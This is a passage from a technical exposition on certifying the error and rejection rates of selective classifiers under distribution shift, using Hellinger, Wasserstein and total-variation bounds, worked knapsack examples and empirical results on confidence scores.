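provided ρ is below a limit that depends on μ and v. The proof treats the square roots of a distribution's probabilities as a vector of length 1. The inner product of the vectors for P and Q is 1 − H², so a bound on H limits the angle between them, and this angle limits how much an average can change.

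For a loss that is always 0 or 1, such as an accepted error, the formula is exact and has a simple geometric form. The error mass under P is the squared sine of an angle, which is about 8.1° for a mass of 2%. A Hellinger budget of 0.1 lets the adversary increase this angle by the angle whose cosine is 0.99, which is also about 8.1°. The worst accepted error mass is therefore the squared sine of 16.2°, or about 7.8%. By the same calculation, an 8% rejection rate can rise to about 17.2%. The search over Chow's loss gives a selective risk of at most about 8.5%.

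If the system made no errors under P, its error rate under Q would be at most 2% for the same bound on the shift. Removing 2 points of error under P therefore lowers the worst-case error under Q by almost 6 points.

The certificate uses only the mean and variance of the loss, so it requires no knowledge of the model's internal structure. Weber and colleagues applied it to large image and language models, including EfficientNet-B7 and BERT, and claim the first informative certificate of this kind on ImageNet. Their theorem covers accepted errors and rejections because each is a loss between 0 and 1, although it is not stated in terms of abstention.

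### Paying for distance

Neither of these distances accounts for how similar two inputs are, so brightening every photograph slightly could count as the largest possible shift. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses Wasserstein distance.

Wasserstein distance, also called transport distance, measures the least average distance over which one must move the mass of P to obtain Q. The adversary can move a few inputs far or many inputs a little. Assume that each input keeps its true label when it moves, and let dᵢ be the distance from point i to the nearest input that the system would accept and mislabel. If point i has mass pᵢ and the adversary moves a fraction mᵢ of it, the worst accepted error mass within budget B is given by

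maximize Σᵢ pᵢmᵢ, subject to Σᵢ pᵢdᵢmᵢ ≤ B and 0 ≤ mᵢ ≤ 1.

This is the fractional knapsack problem, which asks how to fill a limited capacity with the most valuable items when items can be divided. Each unit of probability mass is worth the same to the adversary, so the adversary should first move the points nearest to an accepted error.

Suppose there are ten points of mass 0.1, at distances 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the budget is 0.04.

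| Distance to an accepted error | Cost of moving the whole point | Fraction moved | Error mass added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | all | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | all | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | all | 0.100 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | one third | 0.033 |
| 0.4 or more | at least 0.04 | none | 0 |

In the worst case, the accepted error mass is one third, although the system mislabels only 10% of the original inputs. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018) give the same greedy solution for the probability of landing in any "unsafe set" in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, and credit it to two papers from 2016. For selective classifiers, the unsafe set is the set of accepted errors.

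The dual program puts a price λ on each unit of distance. For every λ that is not negative,

worst accepted error mass ≤ λB + Σᵢ pᵢ·max(0, 1 − λdᵢ).

With λ = 10/3, the first term is 0.133 and the sum is 0.1 + 0.067 + 0.033 = 0.2, so the total is again one third.

### What abstention gains and what it costs

Replacing dᵢ with the distance to the nearest rejected input gives the worst rejection rate. To see how the two interact, suppose the distances in the example come from a linear classifier that never abstains. Nine points are on the correct side of its boundary, at distances 0.1 to 0.9, and the mislabelled point is on the wrong side, at distance 0.2.

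Suppose the system now rejects every input within 0.05 of the boundary. None of the ten points is that close, so nothing changes under P. To cause a new error, the adversary must move a point across the whole rejected band, which adds 0.05 to the distance it must move. The budget allows exactly two such moves, which use 0.015 and 0.025 of it, so the worst accepted error mass falls from 33% to 30%.

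But the adversary can now also cause rejections, which require little movement because the band lies in front of the boundary. Pushing the two nearest correct points and the mislabelled point into the band uses 0.035 of the allowed shift, and the remaining 0.005 is enough to move a fifth of the next point's mass. The worst rejection rate is therefore 32%, up from zero.

The assumption that labels never change can also be relaxed. *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) lets the adversary change a label, which counts as moving the point a fixed distance κ. The distance from a correctly labelled accepted point to an error is then min(dᵢ, κ). With κ = 0.15 in the ten-point table, the budget covers the first four points and the worst accepted error mass rises to 40%. For linear classifiers without abstention, the paper writes the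 worst and best misclassification rates as linear programs, which took 0.05 seconds to solve for 1,000 training points.

### Using certified distances

For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary has a simple formula. For a neural network, finding the nearest accepted error exactly is as hard as exact verification, but a verifier can often prove that no accepted error lies within some radius of point i, and that radius is a lower bound on dᵢ.

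Substituting the certified radius for dᵢ never overstates the distance a point must move, so the program allows every shift within the real adversary's budget and possibly others. Its maximum is therefore still a valid upper bound but may be looser. If every certified radius in the ten-point example were half the true distance, the bound would rise from 33% to 45%, as it would if the budget doubled.

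The accepted error that an attack finds may not be the nearest one, so its distance is at least dᵢ. Using these distances in the knapsack gives a lower bound on the worst case.

Verifiers often test only one radius ε. The designer then has to assign distance 0 to every input without a certificate and ε to every input with one. As long as the total does not exceed 1, this gives

worst accepted error mass ≤ uncertified fraction + B/ε.

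In the earlier example of a network with certificates for 600 of 1,000 images, suppose ε is 8/255 and the adversary changes images by 1/255 on average, measured by the largest change to any brightness value. The adversary can then push at most one image in eight beyond the certified radius, so the bound on this sample is 40% + 12.5% = 52.5%. The earlier bound of 40% applied only if no image changed by more than ε.

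### Adding noise instead of finding distances

Kumar and colleagues avoid calculating distances by adding random noise to each input before the model sees it. Let σ be the standard deviation of Gaussian noise. If two inputs are a distance d apart, the total variation distance between their noisy versions is

ψ(d) = erf(d/(2√2·σ)),

where erf is the error function from statistics. The average score of the noisy model, on any scale from 0 to 1, therefore changes by at most ψ(d) when an input moves by d. Because ψ is concave, an average move of B changes the average score by at most ψ(B), however the adversary divides the budget among inputs.

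When B is a tenth of σ, ψ(B) is about 4%. The theorem concerns accuracy-type scores, but it also covers accepted errors and rejections, since these are scores from 0 to 1, so neither rate can change by more than about 4 points. The noise also turns a transport budget of B into a total variation budget of ψ(B), so the three-group program applies with 0.04 in place of 0.05. If the noisy system has the same rates under P as in the original example, then after the shift its accepted error mass is at most 6% and its selective risk at most about 6.5%.

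In practice, noise is likely to make those starting rates worse, so a larger σ gives a smaller change but a less accurate system. The method needs only one noisy copy of each input and no assumption about the network. Kumar and colleagues use it to certify accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs under changes in colour balance, hue, brightness and saturation. They measure distance by the transformation's settings rather than by pixels, so a strong colour cast can count as a small distance even though it changes every pixel. The noise must then consist of random transformations of the same kind, and two transformations in a row must be equivalent to one with the combined settings.

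### A 2026 bound with a gap in its proof

Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose a simpler bound. If a model's loss can change by at most L per unit of distance, they claim that

average loss under Q ≤ average loss under P + L × Wasserstein distance.

The preprint's bound multiplies a limit on how fast the network's output can change by a limit on how fast the loss changes with the output. It therefore does not apply to the ordinary error count, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. It does not cover abstention either.

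A more serious problem is that the proof compares the average loss at two inputs but uses the label distribution of the first input for both. Suppose the true label is 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it, and the model always outputs 0. If P puts all its mass at 0.49 and Q puts all its mass at 0.51, the Wasserstein distance is 0.02. The model's output never changes, so L is 0 and the bound implies that the loss cannot increase. But the absolute difference between output and label rises from 0 to 1. The labelling rule is the same under both distributions, so the example satisfies the preprint's assumption of covariate shift.

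The inequality is correct if each input keeps its label when it moves, as in Kumar and colleagues' setting and in one of the preprint's worked examples. It can then also be adapted to accepted errors by using the function max(0, 1 − λd) from the dual of the knapsack as the loss. This function is never below the error count and changes by at most λ per unit of distance. The result is the dual bound above.

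### Sampling error

All these programs depend on quantities under P, which the designer has to estimate. This is easy for the three-group program. If 200 of 10,000 fresh labelled inputs are accepted errors, an exact binomial calculation gives a 99% upper confidence bound of just under 2.4% on the rate under P. Using this bound raises the worst accepted error mass from 7% to just under 7.4%.

With transport distance, one might center the ball on the sample and enlarge it until it probably contains P. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give a sufficient radius, but in n dimensions it shrinks only as N^(−1/n) for large N, where N is the number of examples. Halving the radius then takes 2ⁿ times as much data, or 1,024 times as much in ten dimensions. The data required for photographs with thousands of pixels would be impossible to collect. The approach fails completely with Hellinger distance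 because, as Weber and colleagues note, every continuous distribution is at distance 1 from a finite sample. They instead use confidence bounds on the mean and variance of the loss.

The dual of the knapsack offers a similar escape. For a fixed λ, the bound depends on P only through the average of max(0, 1 − λd), which always lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q within distance B of P satisfies

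accepted error mass ≤ λB + sample average of max(0, 1 − λdᵢ) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where n is now the number of fresh labelled inputs. The number of dimensions does not appear. If 10,000 inputs had the same pattern of distances as the ten points, the bound with 99% confidence would be about 35% instead of 33%. The designer must choose λ before seeing these inputs, for instance by solving the knapsack on a separate sample. Certified radii can again replace the true distances.

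### Choosing the budget

A certificate for a budget of 0.05 does not cover a shift of 0.06. Labelled data from P cannot show how far Q will move, and it is easier to prove from unlabelled data from Q that a budget is too small than that it is large enough. If the probability of any event changes by 6 percentage points, the total variation distance is at least 0.06, but the samples may miss a change elsewhere.

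The designer can instead start from the worst acceptable result and calculate the largest budget that still guarantees nothing worse. In the original example, limiting the accepted error mass to 5% allows a total variation distance of up to 0.03, and limiting the selective risk to 5% allows up to 0.026. In the ten-point example, limiting accepted errors to 20% allows an average move of up to 0.01. Someone who knows the application must then judge whether larger shifts are plausible.

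This judgement is easier when the designer knows what kind of shift to expect. Weber and colleagues consider changes in class proportions as one special case. Suppose the share of patients with a disease rises from 10% to 15%, while scans within the healthy and sick groups look the same as before. The total variation distance is then 0.05. If the system accepts and mislabels 1% of healthy patients and 11% of sick ones, its accepted error mass rises from 2% to 2.5%. The general bound is 7% because it also covers a Q that puts all the extra mass on scans the system accepts and mislabels.

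Kuhn and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in robust optimization, where guarding against every possible outcome can make decisions too conservative. Adding plausible constraints to the linear program, such as limits on each class or hospital, reduces this pessimism, but the certificate does not cover an adversary who violates one of them.

### Selectors without certificates

Measured results show how much less harm natural shifts can do than the worst case. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) tests selectors that accept an input when a confidence score exceeds a threshold. It uses trained networks without changing them and averages the selective risk over all possible fractions of accepted inputs. The table shows results for EVA, an image classifier with 88.76% accuracy on ImageNet. Each shifted test set also contains the ordinary images.

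| Confidence score | Ordinary images | With corrupted images | With unknown classes | With unknown classes, accepting at most 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two highest raw scores | 2.39% | 4.77% | 11.7% | 1.04% |
| Highest label probability | 3.38% | 5.93% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Energy, a smoothed maximum of the raw scores | 6.90% | 11.1% | 18.1% | 27.3% |

Adding corrupted images roughly doubled the best score's average risk. For photographs of wild animals, the same score's average risk was no higher at new locations (10.0%) than at familiar ones (10.2%). On product reviews by new users, its average risk rose from 12.5% to 14.2%.

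The last column shows that a strict threshold does not always help. With unknown classes present, the energy score's average risk was higher over accepted fractions of up to 10% than over all accepted fractions, because it often assigned high confidence to images that fit none of the network's labels.

The test set with unknown classes allows a rough comparison with a certificate. About 25.7% of its images come from outside ImageNet's classes, so if such images never occur under P, the total variation distance between the test set and the ordinary images is 0.257. A system that accepts everything has an error rate of 11.2% on ordinary images, and the certificate limits its error rate on the mixture to 36.9%. This limit is nearly tight, because every image from an unknown class is an error and the actual rate is about 34%. For a selector that accepts only 10% of ordinary images, however, the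 same distance allows a selective risk of 100%. The measured average for the best score is far lower, at 1.04%, because the added images were not chosen adversarially.

In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) use the Neyman–Pearson lemma to identify the ideal score, which is the density of inputs that h labels correctly divided by the density of inputs that h labels wrongly. Accepting the inputs with the highest ratios gives the lowest selective risk for any given accepted mass. They approximate the ratio by comparing an input's distance from correctly classified training examples with its distance from misclassified ones, and combine the result with the gap between raw scores.

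On ordinary ImageNet and three shifted versions, this reduced the EVA model's average risk from 4.11% with the gap alone to 3.86%, compared with 5.43% for the highest label probability. On the shifted product reviews, the best combination reached 13.6%, against 13.9% for the highest label probability. These improvements are useful but are not a guarantee. Both densities in the ideal ratio depend on Q, so a new Q can change which inputs should be accepted, but the approximation learns the densities from training examples.

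A deployed system also needs one fixed threshold, but Liang and colleagues leave that choice to future work and measure only how well each score ranks the test inputs. A threshold that gives the desired selective risk under P may accept too many or too few inputs under Q. Neither group searched for the worst Q.
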